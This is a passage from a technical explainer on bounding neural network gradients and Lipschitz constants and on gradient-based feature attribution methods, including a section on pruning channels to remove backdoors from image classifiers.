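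| 6 layers, convolutional, TinyImageNet | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 |

The times in seconds are for the new method without splitting. Up to a minute of splitting lowered the first bound from 688 to 397, but the second only from 5,473 to 5,459. The improvement over the product of layers grows with depth, from about fivefold in the first row to about 3,500-fold in the last. Nobody knows the true constants for these networks, so even the best bounds may be far too high. Shi and colleagues say their method still has difficulty with networks that have tens of convolutional layers.

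Bounding the derivatives also gives a separate range for each feature's derivative, which can show whether it is positive or negative. Shi and colleagues applied this to a network that predicts whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 people, they let one feature vary over its whole range in the data, held the others fixed, and bounded the derivative. If the lower limit was above zero, the predicted score had to rise with that feature. They could show this for working hours in 98% of cases, education in 58% and age in 40%. RecurJac's looser ranges gave 95%, 55% and 32%. In the remaining cases, either the score doesn't always rise or the range is too loose to show that it does.

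### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP, a method from 2019, uses limits on how much each unit's output can change between any two network inputs, rather than tracking on/off patterns. Let v be the change in what a unit receives and z the change in what it outputs. Because the unit's slope is between 0 and 1, z lies between 0 and v, so z(v − z) is never negative.

There is one such term for each unit. LipSDP multiplies each term by a non-negative weight λ and looks for the smallest L that satisfies

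(change in output)² + sum of λz(v − z) ≤ L² × (length of change in input)²

for all possible changes. The sum is never negative, so the output can change by at most L times the change in the input, which makes L a valid Lipschitz bound. Finding the best weights is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard solvers handle reliably at moderate sizes.

For the two-unit network, the true Lipschitz constant over all inputs is √26, or about 5.10, the length of the gradient (1, 5). LipSDP also gives 5.10, while the product of layers gives 10.05. LipSDP gives a tighter bound because it accounts for how the two units respond to the same change in the input, instead of using the worst case for each layer separately.

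*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) shows how to bound the gradient for any chosen group of features by keeping only their columns in the first weight matrix. For the two-unit network, this gives 1 for x₁ and 5 for x₂, which are the true largest slopes. A faster version of LipSDP, which uses a single weight λ for all the units in a layer, gives about 1.21 for x₁. Selecting columns this way requires a separate calculation for each feature, whereas bounding the Jacobian covers all the features at once.

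LipSDP's main drawback is that it is slow, because its matrix contains every unit in the network. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests on networks with 60 units per layer, LipSDP took 4 seconds for 5 layers and 417 seconds for 25 layers.

### Solving one layer at a time

Each layer is connected only to its neighbours, so most of LipSDP's matrix is zero. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) uses this structure to split the large condition into an equivalent series of small ones, one for each layer. It solves them in order, each time passing the next one a matrix that summarises the layers so far.

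The split is exact, but the method chooses each layer's weights λ before reaching most of the later layers, so the bound is valid but usually looser than LipSDP's. A second version, ECLipsE-Fast, calculates one weight per layer from a formula, so it needs no solver.

Both versions bound the slope over all inputs, while the 2025 methods bound it only within a ball around a chosen input. At each layer, these methods already have a bound on how fast each unit's input can change. Multiplying this bound by the ball's radius limits the values the unit can receive, which narrows the range of its slope. For example, a tanh unit that receives between 2 and 3 has a slope between about 0.01 and 0.07, instead of between 0 and 1. Xu and Sivaranjani proved that narrower slope ranges never make the best LipSDP bound worse.

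The square in the two-unit example fits inside a ball of radius √2 around zero. The first unit's input is 10 at the centre and changes by at most √26 per unit of distance, so it stays between about 2.8 and 17.2. The second unit's input stays between about 2.9 and 17.1. Both units are always on within the ball, so the method merges the two layers into one linear layer with the weights (1, 0), which are the correct slopes.

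Xu and Sivaranjani tested the methods on random ReLU networks with 5 inputs, 2 outputs and 60 units per layer. The local bounds cover a ball of radius 1, and the others cover all inputs.

| Method | 20 layers: bound | Seconds | 25 layers: bound | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layers | 2,694 | – | 106,596 | – |
| LipSDP, one weight per unit | 1.6 | 211 | 7.9 | 417 |
| LipSDP, one weight per layer | 4.3 | 102 | 31 | 186 |
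| ECLipsE | 4.8 | 37 | 34 | 44 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 24 | 0.04 | 270 | 0.05 |
| Local, most accurate version | 3.8 | 55 | 0.002 | 36 |
| Local, one weight per layer | 4.7 | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| Local, formula only | 23 | 0.3 | 206 | 0.3 |

For these networks, the product-of-layers bound was over a thousand times too large. Even ECLipsE-Fast, which took 0.05 seconds, gave a bound at least 100 times smaller.

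The benefit of a local bound was inconsistent. With 25 layers, the most accurate local version gave a bound of 0.002, so the network is almost flat inside the ball. With 20 layers it gave 3.8, which is looser than the LipSDP bound of 1.6 that holds everywhere. In that case, solving one layer at a time loosened the bound more than using a smaller region tightened it.

The same happened in larger networks with 100 units per layer and a smooth activation function. To finish within an hour, LipSDP had to split these networks into 10-layer pieces and multiply the results. With 40 layers, LipSDP gave a bound of 443 for all inputs, and the most accurate local version gave 0.00005 for the ball, which is 8.6 million times smaller. With 60 layers, LipSDP gave 5,743 and the local version gave 6,496.

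Local bounds become more accurate as the ball shrinks. For a network with 30 layers of 128 units, the gradient at the centre of the ball had a length of 0.0015, while the product-of-layers bound was about 3 × 10¹⁰. The most accurate local bound fell sharply once the radius shrank to 1/25, and for the smallest balls it came close to the gradient's length. It could hardly have been lower, because the ball contains the centre and the bound therefore can't fall below the gradient's length there.

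All these networks had random weights and only five inputs, so the results are better evidence of how the methods scale than of how tight the bounds would be for a trained image classifier. As of July 2026, Luo and colleagues still describe an inherent trade-off between speed, tightness and network size. Products of norms are fast but loose, semidefinite programs are tighter but need a lot of computation, and exact methods work only for small networks.

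### Attention has no global bound

Language models contain attention layers, whose gradients have no finite global bound. Each token's output is a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. To get the weights, the layer scores pairs of tokens by dot product and converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Because a score is a product of two inputs, its slope with respect to one input grows with the size of the other.

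Two tokens that are single numbers, a and b, are enough to show the problem. Suppose the first token's scores are a × a for itself and a × b for the second token, and its output is the weighted average of a and b. At a = 0, both scores are 0, so each weight is one half and the output is b/2. If a rises by a small amount ε, the second token's score rises by εb and its weight rises by about εb/4. The weighted average then rises by about ε/2 + εb²/4, so the slope for a is

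1/2 + b²/4.

The slope is 25.5 when b = 10 and about 2,500 when b = 100. It has no upper limit, so the layer has no global Lipschitz constant.

Within a bounded region, an attention layer's slope has a limit. Luo and colleagues review several formulas for bounding it, and the bounds generally grow with the number of tokens and the size of the inputs. One of the tighter bounds, for a ball of radius δ and n tokens, is roughly proportional to δ²√n when δ is large. If the weight matrices in that formula have a norm of 1, a radius of 10 and 1,000 tokens give a bound of about 11,000 for a single layer. Multiplying such bounds over dozens of layers would give an enormous bound for the whole model.

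## What does a small or a large upper bound prove about a feature?

A small upper bound on a feature's slope limits how much the feature can change the output, so it can prove that the feature hardly matters. No upper bound can prove that a feature does matter, because even a large one only shows that a large effect is possible.

### What a small bound rules out

Suppose the slope for feature j is at most L in absolute value throughout a region. If feature j moves a distance d within the region while the other features stay fixed, the output changes by at most L × d, because the change is the integral of the slope along the path. If L times the feature's range is tiny, the feature has almost no effect on the output in that region.

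The same limit, applied to a logit difference, can guarantee that changing a feature won't change the decision. Suppose a bank's model gives a 40-year-old applicant a logit difference of 2 in favour of "will repay", and the slope for age never exceeds 0.03 per year between the ages of 18 and 80, with the applicant's other features held fixed. Age can move by at most 40 years within that range, so it can change the difference by at most 40 × 0.03 = 1.2. This is less than 2, so no other age in the range would have led to a refusal. With more than two classes, the product must be smaller than the logit difference for every rival class.

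The guarantee covers one feature at a time. Take f = x₁ + x₂ at the point (0.75, 0.75), where f = 1.5, and let each feature move by up to 1. Both slopes are 1, so moving one feature can lower f by at most 1, which cannot make it negative. Moving both down by 1 lowers f to −0.5. To show that a group of features cannot make f negative together, one has to multiply each feature's slope by the distance it can move and add up the products. Here the sum is 2, which is more than 1.5.

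### One constant for the whole network

The Lipschitz constant of the whole network covers changes to all the features at once. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the general rule. If L limits how fast the list of logits can change, the answer stays the same for every input change shorter than

(highest logit − second-highest logit) / (√2 × L).

The √2 is needed because the highest logit can fall while the second-highest rises. With a gap of 3 and L = 1, the safe distance is about 2.1. Once L is known, computing this distance for any given input takes a single run of the network. The network's answer is guaranteed not to change within this distance, but it may still be incorrect.

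For an ordinary network, multiplying the layers' norms usually gives such a large L that the safe distance is too small to be useful. Brau and colleagues therefore recommend building networks from layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and training the networks to produce large gaps between logits.

A single Lipschitz constant doesn't rank features, however tight it is, because it sets the same limit for all of them. The linear model 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1 has a constant of 5. Adding a thousand features with zero weight leaves the constant at 5, so 5 is a valid bound for each of those features as well as for x₁ and x₂.

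### Why a large bound proves nothing

A per-feature bound may be large only because it is loose. In the two-unit network of the previous section, the simple bounds for x₂ were 10 in a square where the output didn't depend on x₂. Better algorithms reduce this looseness, but even a tight bound can be large because of a steep slope that has little effect on the output.

Consider

f = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂),

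with both features between 0 and 1. The slope for x₁ is always 1. The slope for x₂ is 10 cos(1000x₂), which reaches 10, so x₂ is ten times as important by largest slope. But the sine term always lies between −0.01 and 0.01, so x₂ can never move the output by more than 0.02, while x₁ can move it by 1. By this measure x₁ is fifty times as important.

The bound of 10 is exact, and it is nearly reached over very short steps. Moving x₂ from 0 to 0.001 changes the output by 0.0084, close to the limit of 0.01. Over the whole range the limit is 10, which is 500 times the true maximum change. The slope changes sign about every 0.003 units, so the rises and falls cancel, which the bound doesn't account for. Averaging the absolute slope wouldn't help much, since the average for x₂ is still about 6.4.

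A function can also be steep for only a small share of inputs. The function ReLU(100x − 99) has a slope of 100 when x is above 0.99 and 0 when x is below that. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, small changes to x have no effect for 99% of inputs, and moving x from 0 to 1 changes the output by only 1.

### Removing backdoors by pruning channels

Despite these problems, a large bound might still be a useful warning sign. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, using image networks with backdoors, where the trigger might be a patch of only 3 by 3 pixels. They scored each channel, which is the output of one learned filter within a layer, rather than each input feature.

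The reasoning was that such a small patch can change the answer only if some channels respond strongly to the trigger. The bound on how fast a channel can change with the image is again a product of norms, ending with the norm of the channel's own weights. The earlier layers contribute the same factor to every channel in a layer, so the ranking within a layer depends only on each channel's own weights. The method deletes every channel whose bound is more than a set number of standard deviations above its layer's average.

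In one network with a known trigger, Zheng and colleagues measured how much each channel's output changed when they added the trigger to an image. The channels whose output changed most tended to have high scores. The researchers then tested the pruning on a ResNet-18 against seven attacks on each of two data sets.

| Data set | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
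|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 2.8% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 97.5% | 1.9% | 63.4% | 62.4% |

The method computes the score from the weights alone, so it needs no data, and it took under three seconds on an ordinary processor.

They held up less well in a much larger comparison. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, tested 16 defences in 122,236 experiments, using eight attacks, three data sets and four types of network. In the median case, channel pruning by Lipschitz bound did about as well as fine-pruning, a 2018 method that deletes the channels least active on clean images and then briefly retrains the network. But it sometimes left the backdoor working, and its loss of accuracy varied far more than fine-pruning's. With EfficientNet, the typical loss was much higher. Unlike fine-pruning, though, the Lipschitz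 method needs no clean images.

The mixed record is expected, given how upper bounds work. If a trigger changes the image by a distance d and a channel's output by an amount c, the channel's Lipschitz constant is at least c/d, and so is any valid upper bound on it. A low enough bound therefore rules out a strong response to that trigger, but a high bound doesn't show that the channel responds to it. Dunnett and colleagues also point out that most channels respond to the trigger to some extent, so no clear line separates channels that carry the backdoor from those that don't. Choosing the threshold is also hard, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether the backdoor is gone.

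The scores aren't strictly upper bounds, because Zheng and colleagues used a shortcut to compute the norms. For example, a 3-by-3 filter whose weights are all 1 has a norm close to 9 on a large image, because on an evenly grey image it outputs nine times the brightness of each pixel, except at the edges. The shortcut gives 3. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a low bound would be.

### Proving that the output only rises

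A lower bound on the slope can prove that a feature affects the output, which an upper bound can't. If the slope for a feature is at least s throughout a region, and s is positive, raising the feature by d within that region raises the output by at least s × d. Even without a value for s, a proof that the slope is always positive shows that the output rises with the feature.

Such proofs are useful to banks because a better credit history should never make a model less likely to approve a loan. Shi and colleagues obtained some for an income model by computing a range for each slope. *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks* (Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela, 2024) instead uses an upper bound, M, on how fast the slope can change. If the slope at a point is a positive number s, it must stay positive at every point less than s/M away. The paper's algorithm, LipVor,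 measures the slope at a set of points and draws a ball of that radius around each. It keeps adding points until the balls cover the region or it finds a point where the slope is too low.

They first tested the algorithm on a network with ten hidden units that predicted the temperature of a heated rod from position and time. In this set-up the temperature must rise with time. M was 17.58, so a slope of 1 cleared a radius of only 0.057. After 700 steps the algorithm had cleared 66.2% of the region and found 36 points that broke the condition. The researchers retrained the network with a penalty at those points, and the algorithm then cleared the entire region in 581 steps.

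The second network scored job candidates on four ratings by psychologists. Its M was 0.91, and after 423 steps Polo-Molina and colleagues proved that a better rating always raises the overall score.

A loose value of M shrinks the balls, so the algorithm needs more of them, but it can't produce a false proof. The number of features is a more serious obstacle. With M = 0.91, a slope of 0.1 clears a ball of radius 0.11. By volume alone, covering a unit cube takes at least 27 such balls for two features, about 1,400 for four, and 1.5 billion for ten. The method is therefore practical for a table with few features but not for an image.

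### Verified explanations

One can also bound the output directly instead of its slope. In the sine example, suppose the model outputs "yes" when f is positive, and start from x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0, where f = 0.5. The slope bound of 10 guarantees that changing x₂ by less than 0.05 can't change the answer. Bounding the output shows that f stays at or above 0.49 for any x₂, so changing x₂ alone can never change the answer.

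Verified explanations apply this idea to sets of features. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) defines an explanation as a set of features such that, if they stay fixed, changing any or all of the others by at most ε each cannot alter the answer. The explanation is optimal if removing any one feature from the set would break this guarantee.

The algorithm starts with an empty set of irrelevant features and tests the features one by one. For each feature, it uses a verifier, a program that proves statements about networks, to check whether the network's answer stays the same whenever that feature and those already in the set change by up to ε. If the verifier proves that it does, the algorithm adds the feature to the set. Otherwise, the feature becomes part of the explanation. In the sine example with ε = 1, x₂ is irrelevant and the explanation is x₁, even though ranking by largest slope puts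 x₂ above x₁.

For a small network that reads handwritten digits, with ε set to 5% of the brightness range, the average explanation contained 181 of the image's 784 pixels and took about three minutes to compute. The explanation for one image of a "2" included black background pixels as well as the white stroke, because making some of those background pixels white could turn the digit into a "0" or a "3".

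Wu and colleagues compared their method with Anchors, which picks out image segments that seem sufficient for the answer but doesn't prove that they are. The Anchors explanations averaged 495 pixels. When they pasted each explanation onto 1,000 other images, the answer stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digits. They list their own method as 100% robust, but that figure is for changes of at most 5%, a much easier test than replacing the background.

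The result depends heavily on ε. For one image of a "0", every pixel was irrelevant when ε was 1%, because no change that small could alter the answer. As ε increased, more pixels entered the explanation.

The proofs of irrelevance hold with any verifier that never accepts a false statement, even if it sometimes fails to reach an answer. Any feature it can't prove irrelevant stays in the explanation. When Wu and colleagues used a faster verifier of this kind, the average explanation for a digit grew from 181 pixels to 331. The increase came from pixels that the verifier couldn't prove irrelevant, so it isn't evidence that those pixels matter. A large explanation, like a large bound, may reflect only the limits of the method.

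### Ranking features by a proven bound

The order of testing also affects the result. In the earlier example of f = x₁ + x₂ at (0.75, 0.75), with ε = 1, the algorithm would clear whichever feature it tested first and put the other in the explanation, although the two are interchangeable. Being in the explanation is therefore not a measure of importance. Testing the least important features first helps keep explanations small, but it requires ranking the features by importance.

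*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) ranks input features by a proven bound on the logit difference rather than on the slope. It lets one feature at a time move by up to ε and computes a lower bound on the logit difference between the predicted class and its closest rival. Features with the highest lower bounds come first because they seem least able to change the predicted class. For the sine example with ε = 1, the exact minimum logit difference is 0.49 for x₂ and −0.5 for x₁, so this ranking correctly treats x₂ as less important.

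They compared four rankings on networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. The table gives the average number of features in the explanation, so a smaller number is better.

| Features ranked by | Handwritten digits | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured change in confidence when one pixel changes (VeriX) | 94 | 852 | 311 |
| Lower bound on the predicted class's logit (VeriX+, a later version) | 77 | 290 | 223 |
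| Lower bound on the logit difference, by interval propagation | 83 | 287 | 221 |
| Lower bound on the logit difference, by linear bound propagation | 102 | 287 | 204 |

Ranking features by their bounds mostly worked better than ranking them by measured change, often by a wide margin. This is good evidence that bounds can be a useful guide to importance, even though they don't prove that any feature is important. Tighter bounds didn't always rank the features better. Linear bound propagation is generally more accurate than interval propagation, but it gave larger explanations on the digits.

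De Palma and colleagues also sped up the search, mainly by testing many features together at first and by reusing earlier results to find changes that alter the answer. For the traffic signs, the average time fell to 30 seconds, from 477 seconds with the best earlier strategy.

Large networks are still difficult to verify. On a digit-recognition network with 230,000 ReLU units, the verifier had 60 seconds for each question. After about four hours per image, the average explanation had 452 pixels, and the verifier had timed out on every one of them without finding a change that altered the network's answer.

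They solved this by keeping undecided pixels in a separate group and letting them vary too in later tests, which makes it easier to find a change that alters the answer. The method took about 74 minutes per image. Of the 457 pixels in the average explanation, it found such a change for 207 and left 249 undecided. The averages come from only three images.

De Palma and colleagues regard the 207 pixels as clearly decisive, but the search proves less about them than it would under the original definition. Under that definition, the verifier has already proved that varying the irrelevant features alone can't change the answer. If the answer changes once another pixel may also vary, the change to that pixel must have been necessary. Under the new definition, the undecided pixels vary too, and nobody has proved that the answer couldn't have changed with that pixel held fixed.

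## When does a correct gradient give the wrong answer about a feature?

A correct gradient can still be misleading about a feature's importance. It can be close to zero for a feature that the network's answer depends on. It can also be large for a feature that carries no information about the label, though researchers disagree about whether that is an error.

### Saturation

A function saturates when it levels off, so that raising the input further barely changes the output. Take

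f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x).

The function f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) rises from 0 to 0.993 as x rises from 0 to 1, while its slope, 5 exp(−5x), falls from 5 to 0.034. If we add a second feature through the term 0.1x₂, its slope at (1, 1) is about three times that of the first feature, although it contributes only about a tenth as much to the output.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, found the same problem in GoogLeNet. The network gave a photograph of a reflex camera a probability of 0.9938 for the correct label, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966.

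They then took 30 random photographs and raised the brightness of each from black to its normal level. As in the fireboat example, the probability levelled off every time, usually by about 20% of normal brightness. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, but the logits and the outputs of the intermediate layers levelled off too. Taking the gradient of the logit instead of the probability therefore only partly solves the problem. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the gradients of important features shrink once the network has learned them well.

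A ReLU unit saturates completely, because its slope is zero whenever it is off. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give a small example:

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).

At (1, 1) the unit receives −1 and is off, so f = 1 and both slopes are zero. Setting either feature to 0 leaves f at 1, so removing one feature at a time doesn't reveal their importance either. Only setting both to 0 lowers f to 0.

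### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in the same paper, averages the slope along a path instead of taking it at the end. The path usually runs in a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the input x. The score for feature j is

(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × the average of ∂f/∂xⱼ along the line.

For 1 − exp(−5x) with a baseline of 0, the score at x = 1 is 0.993, the full rise in the output. In the ReLU example with a baseline of (0, 0), both slopes are 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so each feature scores 0.5.

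The exact scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, a computer estimates them by averaging the slope at a limited number of points, so comparing their sum with f(x) − f(x′) checks the estimate. For the exponential, the exact value is 0.993. The estimate is 0.77 with 10 evenly spaced points ending at the input and 0.97 with 100, so 10 points are too few. Each additional point takes another forward and backward pass.

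Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, summarise a theorem about methods that meet four conditions: the scores add up in this way, a feature the function doesn't depend on scores zero, networks that compute the same function get the same scores, and the scores for a weighted sum of functions are the same weighted sum of their scores. Every such method averages gradients along a path or a mixture of paths. The straight line is the only single path that also treats interchangeable features alike.

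The scores depend on the baseline, which the theorem doesn't determine. As with gradient times input, a pixel that equals its baseline value always scores zero. Sarpong and Commey list other common choices, including the average input, random training examples and a blurred copy of the image. Each gives the change from a different starting point, and it is often unclear which one a user has in mind.

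The path also passes through inputs unlike the training data. In the camera photograph, pixels on the camera had the largest gradients when the image was dim, and the area above the camera gained importance as the image brightened. Sundararajan and colleagues trust the dim images more because the score rises there. But the explanation then depends mostly on how the network responds to nearly black photographs, which are rare in that data. Some later methods use other paths, such as one that gradually sharpens a blurred image.

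Sundararajan and colleagues also tested the method on 150 images by blacking out the 5,000 highest-ranked pixels, a tenth of each image, 100 at a time. The network's score fell further on average than when they chose the pixels by plain gradient. They warn that the blacked-out images look unnatural, which might itself lower the score.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al., 2017) compares the network's activity on the input with its activity on a reference input. For each unit, it divides the change in the unit's output by the change in the unit's input, and uses this ratio in place of the slope. It then works backwards through the layers as ordinary backpropagation does.

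In the ReLU example with a reference of (0, 0), the unit receives 1 at the reference and −1 at the input (1, 1). Its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is −1/−2 = 0.5, but the slope at the input is 0. Each feature again scores 0.5.

DeepLIFT's ratio also removes sudden jumps in the score. For the function ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input gives a score of 0 just below x = 10 and 10.01 at x = 10.01, where the output is only 0.01. With a reference of 0, DeepLIFT gives a score of 0.01 at x = 10.01, which is the actual change in the output.

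DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, plus a forward pass for the reference. Choosing the reference raises the same difficulty as choosing a baseline. For handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used a black image. For DNA sequences, they used either the typical frequencies of the four letters or several shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the scores across the copies.

Another cost is that the scores can depend on how the network computes its answer, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out. Consider these two networks:

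- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks give identical outputs for every input. At (3, 1) with a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's basic rule gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network, but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

### Features that matter only together

Suppose f is the smaller of x₁ and x₂. At (3, 2), f = 2 and the gradient is (0, 1). Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's basic rule, both starting from (0, 0), also give all the credit to x₂. But f would be 0 if x₁ were 0. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a second rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately and gives each feature a score of 1.

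An exclusive or (XOR) is harder to summarise. It outputs 1 if exactly one of two yes-or-no features is 1, and 0 otherwise. One smooth function that does this is

f = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂,

whose gradient is (1 − 2x₂, 1 − 2x₁). At all four possible inputs, both slopes have size 1, so the gradient correctly shows that changing either feature matters. But the slope for x₁ is positive when x₂ = 0 and negative when x₂ = 1, so its signed average over the four inputs is zero. At the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), both slopes are zero.

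Here integrated gradients can do worse than the plain gradient. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slopes of f in both features start at 1 and fall steadily to −1, so both features score zero. The scores correctly add up to the change in f, which is also zero, but changing either feature at (1, 1) would flip the answer.

The plain gradient at (1, 1) is (−1, −1), which wrongly predicts that setting both features to 0 would raise f by 2. The gradient omits the mixed second derivative, −2, the rate at which one feature's slope changes as the other feature varies. An image with 150,528 input values has about 11 billion pairs of features, so computing the mixed derivative for every pair is impractical.

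### Shattered gradients and SmoothGrad

In a deep network, the gradient may vary so fast that it looks almost like noise, even between nearly identical inputs. Researchers call such gradients shattered. Folding shows how depth can cause this. The layer

2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as x reaches 1. Stacking ten of these layers gives a zigzag of 1,024 straight pieces, with slopes that alternate between 1,024 and −1,024. Two inputs that are 0.001 apart almost always have opposite slopes, and neither slope says anything about the effect of a larger change.

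This network is an extreme case, but CIFAR-10 measurements by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues suggest that the change in an ordinary network's gradient can also become as large as the original gradient well before the input reaches the nearest decision boundary.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added:

SmoothGrad(x) = average of ∇f(x + z),

where each number in z comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The result is the exact gradient of a blurred version of f, whose value at each point is the average of f over the noisy copies.

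In the earlier example, x + 0.01 sin(1000x), the slope swings between −9 and 11. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.003 gives an average slope between 0.89 and 1.11, close to the overall trend of 1. But SmoothGrad does little to correct for saturation unless the noise reaches the steep part of the curve. For 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1, noise with σ = 0.1 raises the score only from 0.034 to 0.038.

Adding more noise makes the smoothed map more stable but less faithful to the plain gradient. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, prove an upper bound for each side of this tradeoff. The bound on how much the map would change if one training example were different shrinks as the noise level σ grows. The bound on the distance between the smoothed map and the plain gradient grows in proportion to σ. These bounds don't give the size of the actual errors, but their experiments on image data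 show the same tradeoff.

In one illustration, Ye and Farnia trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet and compared the networks' gradient maps for the same photograph. The smoothed maps resembled each other much more than the plain ones did, but looked quite different from the plain gradients. Ye and Farnia suggest favouring fidelity when debugging a particular network's mistake, and stability when looking for patterns that would hold for any network trained on similar data. That seems sensible, although a map could be stable across networks and still be wrong.

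### Suppressor variables

Suppose one sensor records a signal s plus some interference d, and a second sensor records only the interference:

- x₁ = s + d
- x₂ = d

If x₁ is a signal s plus interference, and x₂ is the interference alone, which is unrelated to s, then the model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers s perfectly. Its gradient is (1, −1), so both features get the same importance score, although x₂, a suppressor variable, carries no information about s by itself.

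*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical version. A disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of its blood marker differs between them. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so it has a nonzero slope for sex. A doctor who sees this slope may wrongly conclude that one sex is more prone to the disease.

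A suppressor can even outrank the informative feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse two features with correlated noise, of which only x₁ depends on the class. In the best possible classifier, the weight of x₂ divided by the weight of x₁ is

−c × s₁/s₂,

where c is the correlation of the noise, and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations in the two features. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is −1.01. The model has good reason to use x₂, since doing so raises its accuracy from about 87% to 97%.

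The remedies for saturation and noise don't help here. In a linear model, SmoothGrad returns the weight, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT multiply the weight by the feature's difference from its baseline.

### The case against scoring suppressors

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that a feature should get a nonzero score only if it has a statistical association with the true label. They think people who use attributions always assume that scores meet this condition, and draw bad conclusions when the assumption is false.

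An expert may reject a sound model because the gradient highlights a feature irrelevant to the disease. A scientist may report a brain region as a sign of an illness when the model only used it to cancel noise. A hospital may try to help patients by changing a highlighted feature, though this would alter only the model's prediction. A regulator may see a large score for sex or race and suspect discrimination when the model was removing that attribute's effect from another feature. Deletion tests don't expose the problem because the model does get worse without the suppressor.

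Suppressors can provably get high scores, but it is less clear how often they do in image networks. The watermark study by Clark and colleagues partly tested this, because a network could learn to subtract an uninformative watermark that covers part of the animal. If suppression explained the highlighting, the watermark should have scored much higher in networks trained with it on half of each class than in networks that had never seen one, but it didn't. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector that doesn't use the network, so visible edges seem to explain the highlighting better than suppression does.

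### Scoring features by covariance

Haufe and colleagues' alternative, called Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x)).

In the sensor example, the output is s. Its covariance with x₁ is the variance of s, and its covariance with x₂ is zero. Using the output instead of the true label makes the score depend on what the model has learned.

Pattern credits features the model ignores if they are correlated with its output. It also misses features that matter only together. For example, if the two features of an XOR are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, each has zero covariance with the output. Martin and Haufe (2026) make this objection in *cc-Shapley* to methods that consider one feature at a time, including Pattern.

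Methods that consider features together assign importance to suppressors again, as Martin and Haufe show with a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten at breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some noise. Eating 100 grams therefore raises the reading as much as diabetes does. For any given reading, more carbohydrate at breakfast makes diabetes less likely, so Shapley values that keep the correlations in the data give carbohydrates a negative score. Someone could mistake this score for evidence that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

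Martin and Haufe's version calculates what would happen if someone set the other features by hand, which gives carbohydrates a score of zero. But it requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and nobody has one for the pixels of a photograph.

### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the covariance idea to nonlinear models with a method called PatternLocal. It first approximates the model near the input by a linear function, whose coefficients may be the gradient. It then computes each feature's covariance with the linear function's output over the training examples, giving more weight to those near the input.

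Their example combines an XOR-like rule with a suppressor. The label is the sign of s₁s₂, and the features are

- x₁ = s₁ + d
- x₂ = s₂ − d
- x₃ = d

The function (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) recovers s₁s₂. Its gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). At s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the gradient is (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor x₃ scores as high as x₁. The linear function with this gradient, x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, equals s₁ + 2s₂ because the interference cancels. Its covariance with x₃ is therefore zero, and the covariance scores are proportional to (1, 2, 0).

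This derivation assumes that favouring nearby examples doesn't change the covariances between features, which is roughly true only if the neighbourhood is wide. In a very small neighbourhood, the weighted examples spread equally in every direction, the correlations disappear, and the method returns the gradient. In the two-sensor example, if s and d are normally distributed with variance 1 and the weights follow a normal curve with standard deviation 1, x₂ gets half the score of x₁, with the opposite sign, instead of zero.

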